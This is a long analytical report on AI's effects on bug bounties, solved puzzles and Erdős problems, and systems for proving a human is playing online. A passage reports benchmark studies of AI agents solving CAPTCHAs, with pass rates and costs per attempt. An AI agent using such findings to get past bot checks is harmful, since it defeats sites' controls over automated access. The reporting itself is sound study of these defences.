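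Reputation limits do something similar without money. HackerOne scores researchers on how their past reports turned out, and GitHub's new rules give people below a threshold up to four initial submissions. Someone whose reports each have a 5% chance of being valid has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of getting at least one accepted in four tries. With a 25% chance per report, it's 68%. That separates careless finders from careful ones quite well, with little burden on honest newcomers. But a careless finder can open another account and get four more tries.

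Invitation-only events are a stricter version, and Google's have done well. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four, which together produced about 380 reports and $2.9 million in rewards. The rewards averaged about $7,700 a report and made up a sixth of the year's total.

Automated triage uses AI to sort reports before a person reads them. HackerOne sells a service that combines AI agents with human experts, and CoinLab reports that the platform HackenProof handles 70% of submissions with no human and aims for 85% by the end of the year. If a program received 100 reports, 15 of them describing real flaws, and automated triage discarded nine in ten of the bad reports and one in 20 of the real ones, staff would read about 23 reports, 14 of them real. They would review about 1.6 reports for each real flaw, down from nearly 7 without triage.

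The saving would be huge if the program were that good, but Stenberg's experience suggests it would struggle with the hardest part. He finds AI great at spotting bugs but weak at judging whether a bug is a security risk, which is most of what curl's reviewers now have to decide. If the program wrongly discards a flaw, the flaw stays in the software, and the finder may publish it or give up on reporting. Automated triage makes most sense for catching fabricated reports, and the real flaws still have to be repaired.

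Paying for repairs directs money to what is now the main work. The Internet Bug Bounty's 20% share for repairs comes to roughly $300,000 since 2012, or about $20,000 a year across all the projects it covered. Google already pays outsiders for security patches to open-source projects under its *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, and SecurityWeek reports that Google's Android bounty now strongly favours reports that include a proposed fix.

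But AI also makes patches easy to produce. A few of the patches in Anthropic's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. If patches earned rewards, maintainers would soon have a flood of them to review, and a bad patch can do more harm than a bad report. Paying maintainers for their time avoids this because it pays for the review itself. Stenberg asks companies that depend on curl to do so through support contracts. He kept supporting paying customers during the July pause, which gave other companies an obvious reason to sign up, but none did.

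Paying for repairs looks like the most useful remedy but also the hardest to fund, because a company that pays to maintain curl also improves it for its competitors. Reputation limits and a required test case cost little, and most programmes could adopt them immediately.

### Who gained and who lost?

People skilled at finding flaws have probably gained. The biggest rewards went up, the average payment at Google rose, and AI does much of the tedious work of proving that a flaw is real. People who earned a living from simple Chrome bugs have lost most of that income. Newcomers face lower public rates at GitHub and no reward from curl or Node.js, though a beginner with an AI model can now find flaws she would have had little chance of finding a few years ago.

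The effect on software owners depends on whether they have staff. A large company learns of more flaws, pays less for each, and can also run its own tools. Keverenge notes that Google's internal agents have found more than 500 flaws of one common type in its web applications. Volunteers and small teams get better software but a much heavier workload. Stenberg wrote in May that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

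Platforms lost some customers, but they now sell the filtering that the flood has made necessary.

Software users gain whenever someone repairs a flaw before an attacker finds it. In the autumn Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the maintainers rated high severity, and curl brought its October release forward to fix it. The maintainers had not used that rating between October 2023 and at least May 2026. Users are worse off when repairs fall behind, and HackerOne says attackers now start to exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, says the number of AI-found vulnerabilities has overwhelmed Google and is affecting how it delivers Android security fixes. If that's right, the people most at risk are those with older phones, who depend on someone adapting each fix to the version they still run.

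## What is left of crowdsourced puzzles when AI solves them?

People who post puzzles don't all benefit when AI solves them. Crossword setters and people who write hacking challenges already have the answers and want others to enjoy finding them, so a program that solves the puzzle in a second gives them nothing. A historian with a coded letter she can't read wants to know what it says. She is like a company with a bug bounty, which is usually glad to learn of a flaw whether a person or a program found it. But the hobbyists who work on such letters for pleasure may lose that pleasure when the historian gets her answer.

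### Puzzles set for pleasure

Advent of Code, which the programmer Eric Wastl has run every December since 2015, releases a small programming puzzle each day. For ten years, a global leaderboard gave points to the first 100 people to finish each half of the day's puzzle, so a small share of participants using AI could take most of the top places. In 2023, Wastl asked people not to solve puzzles automatically until the day's leaderboard had filled, according to the Wikipedia article *Advent of Code*. Compliance was voluntary, and by December 2024 the fastest times on easy days were under ten seconds, too short to read the puzzle.

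Wastl removed the global leaderboard in 2025. *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (Cassel, 2025) presents this as one of several changes meant to discourage AI, but Wastl's own explanation doesn't mention AI. He writes that the leaderboard had become one of the largest sources of stress for him, the servers and many users. Some people attacked the site with floods of traffic, and many others wrongly decided they were bad programmers because their times were slower. He also complains of people "going way outside the spirit of the contest", which could include AI users, but the other problems would have existed without language models. That year he cut the event from 25 days to 12 because writing the puzzles took so much of his free time.

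Wastl advises people not to use AI on the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf. He leaves enforcement to the groups of friends or colleagues who race each other on private leaderboards under their own rules. That seems sensible, because a group of twenty colleagues can tell when one of them is suddenly solving everything in eight seconds, and can do something about it.

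The event has continued without the ranking, and Advent of Code (2026) has no global leaderboard either. Sponsors, including a trading firm, still paid for the 2025 event (Advent of Code, 2025). *Recap of Advent of Code 2025* (Thompson and Tisue, 2026) reported strong engagement among users of the programming language Scala. Scala users are a small part of the audience, and totals for the whole event are hard to compare because the 2025 edition had half as many puzzles. But the old leaderboard had room for only 100 people at a time, so almost no one else lost a prize when it was removed.

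A computer program surpassed human solvers at crossword tournaments earlier, and the tournaments changed very little. The computer scientist Matt Ginsberg unofficially entered his program Dr.Fill in the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2012, and it finished about 141st of roughly 600. In 2021, with help from researchers at Berkeley, it outscored more than a thousand people. The tournament was online that year because of the pandemic, but it has since returned to a hotel in Stamford, Connecticut, where people solve on paper in one room and the best human wins the prize.

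In the MIT Mystery Hunt, teams spend a January weekend on a chain of puzzles that leads to a coin hidden on campus. Solvers have long used search engines and their own software, so a ban on programs would break with the hunt's customs. But the hunt has an unusual protection against AI, because the winning team has to write the next year's hunt, which takes months of unpaid work. A team that let a model do the solving would gain little else by winning.

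### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Historians want to know what old coded letters say, but they rarely want to know badly enough to spend weeks on one. In 1809 an officer on Napoleon's side sent General Marmont a briefing on French and allied troop positions, written in about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It went unread for 217 years. Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of it from a 1969 French army journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which different specialists normally do.

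Church told the news agency AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the result, then took it to Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), which carried AFP's story on 16 October, quotes Tomokiyo as saying that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo himself was excited to see old problems solved, but had mixed feelings because the AI seemed to solve them so easily.

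The hobbyists' remaining job is partly to check answers, which is harder for some ciphers than for others. The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how long a coded message must be before only one reading is likely to make sense:

minimum length ≈ bits needed to specify the key / redundancy per letter

English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, so a message of 28 letters is enough to determine the key. If a hundred numbers can each stand for any letter, the key takes 100 × log₂26, or about 470 bits, and the message needs around 147 letters. A solution to a shorter message may read as fluent English and still be wrong.

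Some short ciphers may be in this position. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a two-line, 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*). Within two hours a reader had posted a link to a claimed refutation. Tomokiyo expects some of the problems left on his list to stay unsolved for years, because AI has too little related material to work with.

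### Erdős's thousand questions

Mathematicians also have a public list of puzzles. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems and offered money for hundreds of them. The rewards ranged from $25 into the thousands, depending on how hard he thought the problem was (Quanta Magazine, 2017). In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website, and in August 2025 he added a comment section. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted some progress on one problem there. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him otherwise (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

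AI users arrived at about the same time and started badly. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. That Christmas, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced a solution to problem 333, then learned within hours that Erdős had published one himself in 1977. They succeeded with problem 728 in January. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that by February AI had helped move about 100 problems, most of them obscure, to the solved column.

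Price's best-known result solved a problem about primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. One mathematician had spent seven years on it. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Price is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, but he had a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The model's approach, outlined in heise's *Creative solution*, was to start from a large number and remove its prime factors one at a time in random order. Each number in the resulting sequence divides all the earlier ones, so the sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of reaching each member therefore add up to at most 1, which limits how large the set can be.

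The credit for these solutions went in several directions.

| Problem | What AI contributed | Who took the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 659, on distances between points | Gemini 3 Pro ruled out the last of six awkward cases | Benjamin Grayzel, the student who asked it |
| 1196, on primitive sets | GPT-5.4 Pro found the method | A joint paper by Price, Barreto, Tao and others |
| 119, third part | GPT-5.6 wrote a one-page proof with a mathematician's prompting | The mathematician, Korsky, and the model |
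| Unit distance, from 1946 | An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample | "OpenAI", named as the paper's author |

Grayzel's case shows how hard it can be to divide credit. Earlier mathematicians had proposed the arrangement of points he used and dealt with five of the six cases. The reviewers accepted the last step as new, but noted that the model may have drawn on earlier attempts. In Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026), Grayzel calls the boundary between the AI's novelty and its help "fuzzy".

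### Who collects the reward?

The third part of problem 119 carried a $100 reward. 新智元 announced in the headline of *AI领走埃尔德什100美元赏金！44页顶刊没解的题，它一页纸答出* (2026) that AI had collected the money, but gave no evidence of payment. Payment was unlikely so soon, because the Combinatorics Foundation, which now honours Erdős's rewards, requires publication in a reputable peer-reviewed journal and proof that Erdős offered the reward in print. The foundation can split or refuse a reward as it sees fit, and its conditions in *Erdős Problems* don't mention AI.

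The unit distance problem also came with a small cash prize, according to the Mathematical Association of America. Such prizes can't explain why companies took an interest. A Google DeepMind team solved nine of 353 problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, more than many of the prizes were worth. At $300 for each problem tried, each solution would have cost almost $12,000. The companies wanted a public test of their models, and Bloom's list was a very good one.

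The Clay Mathematics Institute offers far more, $1 million for each of seven problems it chose in 2000. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof, found with AI. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute expects that getting from there to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

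Under rules that the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) set before these events, it pays the million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Clay alone judges whether they do. Even if a journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, Clay couldn't pay before January 2029. The institute acknowledges that computer checking of proofs was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but it stands by their principles, which it describes as correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It hasn't said who would get the money.

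The one Millennium Prize awarded so far suggests that the money may not matter much. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and he turned down the prize when the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded it to him in 2010.

### Must solvers disclose AI?

Disclosure rules vary with what each institution is trying to protect.

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the nonbinding *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They ask mathematicians to include a section in each paper disclosing the tools they used, to look for and credit the earlier work behind an AI's answer, and to take full responsibility for errors. They also want credit to go only to people. Listing "OpenAI" as an author doesn't fit that rule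 well, though a company is made up of people.

MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, is more restrictive. It may accept AI help with editing or translation if the user documents it, but it warns that users who often post AI-polished text can break its rules even if they disclose it.

| Institution | Position on AI help | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Wastl's Advent of Code | Advice against it; private leaderboards decide | The solver's own practice |
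| MathOverflow | Mostly limited to language help, with disclosure | Readers' time and trust |
| Leiden Declaration | Allowed, with disclosure; only people get credit | Attribution and responsibility |
| The Combinatorics Foundation | No stated rule | The reward for a new, accepted solution |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | No decision on who would be paid | Correctness and human understanding |

Disclosure works better here than in programming contests because a mathematician who admits using AI can still publish a correct result, whereas a contestant who admits it is disqualified. But disclosure doesn't help with the volume of papers. Bloom says people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked and that no human has read. As with bug reports, somebody then has to decide whether each one is worth reading.

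### What do Foldit's volunteers do now?

AI has already solved the kind of puzzle that Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, set its players. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and for decades biologists struggled to predict the shape from the chain. From 2008, Foldit let anyone pull a protein around on screen, with a score that rose as the shape became more physically plausible. In 2011 its players took about three weeks to produce a model good enough for scientists to work out the structure of a monkey-virus enzyme, which specialists had failed to determine for over a decade.

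In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in an international test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for some 200 million proteins, so there was little reason left to ask volunteers for ordinary predictions.

Foldit players already had work besides predicting protein structures. In a 2019 study, Brian Koepnick and colleagues made 146 proteins that players had designed from scratch, and 56 folded into stable structures. After AlphaFold came out, the developers built it into the game. Players can now submit a design and see what structure AlphaFold predicts for it. If the prediction matches the design, the protein is more likely to work. In other puzzles, players have designed molecules that might become drugs or fitted models to blurry experimental data.

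AlphaFold therefore went from competing with Foldit players to checking their work, much as a chess engine checks a player's moves after a game. But AI may displace volunteers in protein design too. Since 2022, David Baker's laboratory, where Foldit began, has released AI programs that design proteins automatically. Volunteers increasingly provide answers that scientists could get elsewhere. Many of them may not mind, since they can still play the game.

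### Is a solved puzzle a gain or a loss?

The argument that AI solutions are pure gain is strongest for puzzles nobody was working on. Church's letter had sat in an online archive, and he notes that historians leave many ciphers unattended because they have more important problems. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen expects AI working with groups of historians to produce many advances, which he didn't think possible a year earlier. Amateurs gain too. Grayzel talks of "citizen mathematicians", and Bloom was surprised that, before OpenAI's unit distance result, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and students rather than companies.

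Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure Erdős problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones. AI is clearing away the obscure problems, but it is also solving some in the core. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open conjectures for a benchmark in August 2026, and 17 of them had been solved by 29 October, many in a single release by OpenAI.

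On the opposing view, unsolved puzzles were valuable in themselves because they gave people a reason to learn a subject, a chance to be first, and strangers to talk to about it. Van Doorn met Tao because neither of them had the answer. If a model had posted a proof the day before, they would have had much less to argue about. Clay makes a version of this argument too, since it offered the prizes partly to show the public that mathematics is full of important unsolved problems.

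The loss is more serious when the puzzles can't be replaced. Wastl writes new ones every year, and beginners can still enjoy last year's after an AI has solved them. The supply of letters from 1809 is fixed, though archives surely hold more than Tomokiyo has listed. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because solutions raise new questions. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. But amateurs need open questions that are easy enough for them to solve, and the models solve those first.

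Noga Alon of Princeton has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has stopped trying, because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. Tao has stepped away from the community to get on with his own work. Van Doorn says that AI deserves most of the credit for his recent papers and that current systems are far better at mathematics than he is. He still enjoys simplifying and generalising their proofs, as someone might enjoy playing the piano even though machines can play it. He used to work alone, but people now write to ask whether he'd like to think about a problem with them.

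## Can a system prove that a human is playing?

A correct mathematical proof is valuable whoever or whatever produced it, but the result of a poker game or ranked contest loses most of its value if a program did the thinking. Several companies now sell ways to tell people from machines online, but these products mostly don't check who did the thinking.

### Four claims about an account

A system could certify that a person is behind an account, that they have only one account, that they approved a particular action, or that they did the thinking. The table applies each claim to a poker room.

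| Claim | How a system might check it | What it would stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person exists behind the account | A puzzle or a selfie | Accounts that a script opens by itself | A bot on an account its owner opened |
| The person has only one account | An iris scan or a tax number | One person in several seats, and banned players who return | One bot per person |
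| The person approved this action | A confirmation on the person's phone | Thieves using a stolen account | A player who approves every move a solver suggests |
| The person did the thinking | Supervision | Bots and real-time assistance | Well-hidden devices |

The owner of a poker bot is a real person, may well have only one account, and approves of everything the bot does. A system could correctly certify all of this even though the other five players at the table are losing money to a program.

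Limiting each person to one account would still help a lot, because cheats could no longer escape the evidence against them by starting a new account. In the earlier chess example, a player who consulted an engine on one move in ten needed nearly 80 games to reach a z-score of 4.5. If she abandons each account after 40 games, a typical account reaches only about 3.2 (4.5/√2), which is too low for a ban by most reasonable standards.

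### How CAPTCHAs stopped working

A CAPTCHA is a test a website sets before a visitor can open an account or buy something. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The designer picks a task that people find easy and programs find hard. Early tests showed distorted letters. Once programs could read those, designers switched to photographs, and later to games such as turning an object the right way up.

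By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. People did worse on distorted text than the published attacks on it. Later studies tested AI agents that look at a web page and click on it as a person would.

| Test | People | Best program |
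|---|---|---|
| Distorted text (Searles and colleagues, 2023) | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| 20 types of modern puzzle (Luo and colleagues, 2025) | 93.3% | 40% |
| Two of those types: picking an animal, and "Bingo" (Liu and colleagues, 2026) | | 100% and 80–90% |
| 27 new types, designed to defeat agents (Liu and colleagues, 2026) | 98.8% | 5.9% |
| Ten types, checking only the answer (Song and colleagues, 2026) | | 90% |
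| Eight of those types, also checking the clicks and drags (Song and colleagues, 2026) | | 45% |

The second and third rows show how quickly a test can stop working. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent tested, which used OpenAI's o3, solved two in five puzzles. Less than a year later, newer models could nearly always pass the Bingo test, in which the user swaps two pictures to complete a row.

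In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) responded with new puzzles that people solve in about half a minute. In some, a shape is visible only while it moves, so no single screenshot contains the answer. They kept a puzzle type only if a cheap Gemini model failed it more than 70% of the time and people passed it more than 90% of the time. The large gap in the table is therefore partly due to this selection. It shows that designers could still find such tasks in early 2026, as they had in every earlier round.

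Liu and colleagues argue that their puzzles are too expensive to attack, since solving 5.9% of them with GPT-5.2 cost $3,122. But in their own results, Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for a total of $6.50. If that total covers all 519 puzzles, each attempt cost about 1.3 cents and each success about 40 cents. A website would therefore have to limit the number of attempts rather than rely on cost to deter attackers.

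Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, also checked how an agent reached its answer, such as whether it dragged a slider plausibly. On the eight types of test that allowed this, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%, which would still give it an 83% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries (1 − 0.55³).

Stronger models released since then haven't made these tests useless. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays a description of an Anthropic transcript from September in which one of the company's most powerful models had to pick the odd shape out of a set and went back and forth for so long that the challenge expired. A single transcript can't show how often that happens.

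CAPTCHAs also put people off. In the 2023 study, between 18% and 45% of participants gave up after seeing the first one, depending on the pay and on whether the CAPTCHA was part of signing up for an account. A CAPTCHA also doesn't show that the person who solved it will be the one using the account, because "CAPTCHA farms" pay workers to solve them for others. A poker bot's owner doesn't need a farm, since he can solve the puzzle himself when he logs in and then let the program play.

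### From puzzles to phones

In April 2026 Google launched a successor to reCAPTCHA, the most common of these tests. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, explains that most visitors will see no puzzle, because software checks them in the background using signals from across Google's services. If something looks suspicious, the site can show a QR code to involve a human. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* describes the change as part of a move towards detecting AI agents as well as ordinary bots. Sites can also let some agents in, since a shop may be happy to sell to a customer's AI assistant.

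Google's new QR check relies more on what a visitor has than on what she can do. According to PrivacySavvy's *Google's New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*, it needs Google Play Services, so it shuts out phones running GrapheneOS or CalyxOS. Needing a phone for every account is a nuisance to someone running thousands of fake accounts, but it hardly matters to someone with one profitable bot.

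Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites, is working on another replacement with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that the group plans to submit its protocol as a standard.

### How a personhood credential works

A website could also ask visitors for proof that someone else has already verified they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

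The holder first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a company or another trusted body. The issuer checks that she is real and that it hasn't given her a credential before, perhaps by accepting only one application per tax number. Her phone then stores a secret that goes with the credential.

When a website asks for proof, her phone doesn't send the secret. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. A simpler proof, that someone knows a secret number x, gives the idea. Everyone can see the value y = gˣ, calculated in arithmetic modulo a large prime, where working backwards from y to x is not feasible. She and the site then repeat these steps:

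1. She picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The site flips a coin.
3. On heads she sends r, and the site checks that gʳ equals t.
4. On tails she sends r + x, and the site checks that gʳ⁺ˣ equals t × y.

Someone who doesn't know x can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who could answer both could subtract r from r + x and get x. A cheat therefore passes each round half the time, and passes 20 rounds about once in a million. The site learns nothing about x, since each answer on its own looks like a random number. A credential system also hides which y on the issuer's list belongs to the player.

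The site still needs to stop her from signing up twice. Her phone can calculate a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name, with a function that nobody can reverse:

pseudonym = H(secret, site name)

The result is always the same on one site, so the site would spot a second account at once, and a banned player couldn't return with the same credential. It's different on every other site, so two sites can't tell that they share a customer, even if they compare records with the issuer. This protects privacy but makes enforcement harder, because a cheat banned from one chess site starts with a clean record on the next.

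Issuers need to keep some record of the people they enrol so they can tell when someone applies twice. Adler and colleagues want them to keep as little as possible, and to make credentials expire so that a stolen or sold one stops working. They also want several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single body controls access. But each issuer limits people only to one of its own credentials, so if a poker room accepts five issuers, one person can enrol with all of them and fill five seats.

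*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what a proof-of-personhood system should guarantee, including resistance to one person posing as many, and gives constructions that meet the definitions. It also adds a second kind of credential, which people issue to each other to record real-world dealings and reputation. A chess club could presumably vouch for its members this way, which would be more informative than just confirming that they are human.

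### World ID

World ID is the best-known product for verifying that someone is a unique human. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched it in 2023 as Worldcoin and gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for an eye scan. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to verify them, and the company then issues them a World ID.

The Orb is the strictest of World ID's three levels of verification. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reports that people can also verify with a selfie or a government document, and that each company using World ID picks the level. A selfie is weak evidence that a person even exists, since Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake one. A player who sees that her opponent has a World ID therefore needs to know which check he passed.

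By the company's count, about 17.9 million people, or about one in 450 worldwide, had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. A mass-market game could therefore offer it as an option but would lose nearly all its players if it made it compulsory.

An iris-scanning system also becomes more likely to wrongly refuse newcomers as it grows. Suppose scans of two different people match by accident once in ten billion comparisons. A newcomer compared with 17.9 million earlier users has a 0.18% chance of being wrongly refused, and that chance rises to 55% with eight billion earlier users. A system for the whole world therefore needs far more accurate scans than one for a single country or poker site.

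Two games companies have partnered with World ID, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Rolls Out Upgraded World ID Protocol and Expands Proof-of-Human Partnerships*. Razer, which makes gaming equipment, lets people verify their Razer accounts with World ID, and Mythical Games uses it in games where players own and trade items. In ticketing, a tool called Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified people. It launched with VIP access at some stops on the Bruno Mars tour, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to use it in 2027.

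Ticketing is probably the best fit for the technology, because the seller wants to limit each person to one purchase and it doesn't matter whether the fan did any thinking. In games where items have real value, a one-account limit can likewise stop someone from running a hundred characters that collect items all day, but not from running one such character.

The partners' announcements are evidence that companies want to try the product, not that it reduces bots. The launch coverage by Axios and Crowdfund Insider lists integrations but gives no counts of bots before and after. Razer or Mythical Games could produce useful numbers by comparing how often they ban verified and unverified accounts, but even that comparison would overstate World ID's effect, because honest players are more willing to go through the check. Some of the business customers also have a stake in the product's success.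 Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that the investment firm Pantera and the crypto arm of Bain Capital had bought World's token before becoming early partners for its Zoom tool.

Regulators have mostly objected to how the company collects scans. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop after finding that it gathered more face and eye images than it needed, Torpey reports. A year later Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, because it had given people tokens in exchange for their consent. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 on similar grounds. Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against it.

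The company has since moved away from free coins. In June 2026 it cut staff and announced it would charge the apps that use World ID, shrink its presence in most countries and concentrate on five, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. Dropping the coins would address the complaint about consent but give people less reason to enrol.

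### Rented people

Even a perfect check at enrolment doesn't show who controls the credential afterwards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena, a cryptocurrency network that launched in 2019 and gave each verified person one account. Members had to repeat the verification every few weeks and received rewards for doing so.

The network verified humans, but operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers soon began paying people to turn up for the check and hand over the keys to their accounts, for as little as $2 to $14 every few weeks. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of those controlled about 19%.

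Those prices are tiny compared with what a poker bot can earn. The bot in the earlier ten-cent game made $1 per 100 hands, or $7.50 an hour across ten tables, so it would earn back a $14 rental in under two hours. If a ban already cost its owner $50, the rental would raise his loss to $64. The room would then have 6,400 hands, instead of 5,000, to catch the bot before it became profitable, which is only a small improvement.

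One-person credentials should work better against people who cheat for fun or for a higher rating than against people who cheat for money. A teenager banned from a chess site would have to borrow someone else's identity to come back, and would have no winnings to pay for it. The check is therefore most useful in free games, where it is hardest to persuade newcomers to go through it.

Adler and colleagues suggest regular re-authentication to counter the transfer of credentials. Idena already required that, and its puppeteers paid people to return each time. A face check at every login would make renting a credential more awkward, but the hired person could still log in and then let a program play.

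### Agents with permission

Companies are also building ways for a verified person to send a program in her place. World introduced a tool called AgentKit for this in March 2026. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, treats agents backed by a World ID as verified traffic, which gets them past anti-bot measures. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) covers similar tools for banks.

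These products suit shopping and banking. A bank needs to know that a customer agreed to a payment, but not whether she or her assistant filled in the form. Poker rooms forbid agents even when their owners have given them permission to play. A games company using one of these systems would still need to determine separately whether an agent is playing, and an owner who wants to cheat has no reason to disclose his bot.

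### Who gets left out, and who decides?

Some people don't want a credential, and others can't get one because they lack documents, live far from an Orb or own the wrong phone. World is putting out more Orbs and aims for most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles to be within 5 to 10 minutes of one, but that doesn't help a chess player in rural Kenya. Accepting credentials from many kinds of issuer would work better, though each extra issuer gives cheats another possible account.

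Privacy is harder to judge because people are better protected when they use a credential than when they enrol. Zero-knowledge proofs let holders prove they are human without "revealing anything else" about their identity, as Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, explains in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Enrolment requires more trust. World says the signed image from the Orb stays on the user's phone, and its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, points to its open-source code as reassurance. But users have to trust that the device runs that code, and they can't replace an iris after a leak.

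An issuer that many sites rely on could also shut someone out of all of them. Critics find it uncomfortable that Altman runs a company whose tools make fake video easier and co-founded another that sells protection from it. Adler and colleagues name the power of issuers as one of four main risks, and hope that competition between issuers will limit it. That might work, but a few firms have come to dominate both login systems and phone software.

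### Supervision

None of these systems shows that a person did the thinking, and it's hard to see how better cryptography could. A chess player can read a move off a second screen and play it herself on her own verified account. Operators can look for signs of this in the moves or watch the player.

| Kind of supervision | What it can catch | What gets past it | What the player gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
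| Software on the player's computer | Cheating programs on that machine | A phone or second computer | Deep access to her machine |
| Cameras and a microphone at home | Second screens, helpers in the room | Small hidden devices, perhaps faked video | The privacy of her room |
| Officials in a hall | Nearly everything | Small hidden devices, accomplices | Travel time and money, and sometimes a search |

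Anti-cheat software costs operators little for each extra player, but in chess or poker it can't stop someone from taking advice from another device.

Cameras help with that, as Chess.com's Proctor has shown, but someone has to watch the footage. Suppose a watcher earns $20 an hour and can follow 20 players at once, which comes to $1 per player per hour. Each player in the ten-cent poker game pays about 38 cents an hour in rake, so monitoring would cost the room nearly three times what it earns from each player. A three-hour chess event with 400 players would need 20 watchers and cost $1,200, which is reasonable for an event with prize money. A two-hour Codeforces round with 14,400 entrants would need 720 watchers and cost $28,800.

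An operator can lower the cost of monitoring by using software to flag suspicious moments, or by recording everyone but reviewing only the winners. Players still lose as much privacy, because each has a camera in the room, and it may also record other people in the house.

AI can also fool cameras. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that it could produce avatars good enough to pass selfie and video checks. That year an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. World's Zoom tool guards against this by matching the Orb's image, a live selfie and frames from the call. A contest organiser could use a similar check to make sure that a stronger friend hadn't taken the player's place. But Torpey reports that the "Human" badge stays active for 24 hours after a check by default, and that employers can extend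 this to 30 days. A contest would have to repeat the check during play, and even then it would confirm only whose face was on the screen, so the player could still be getting moves from elsewhere.

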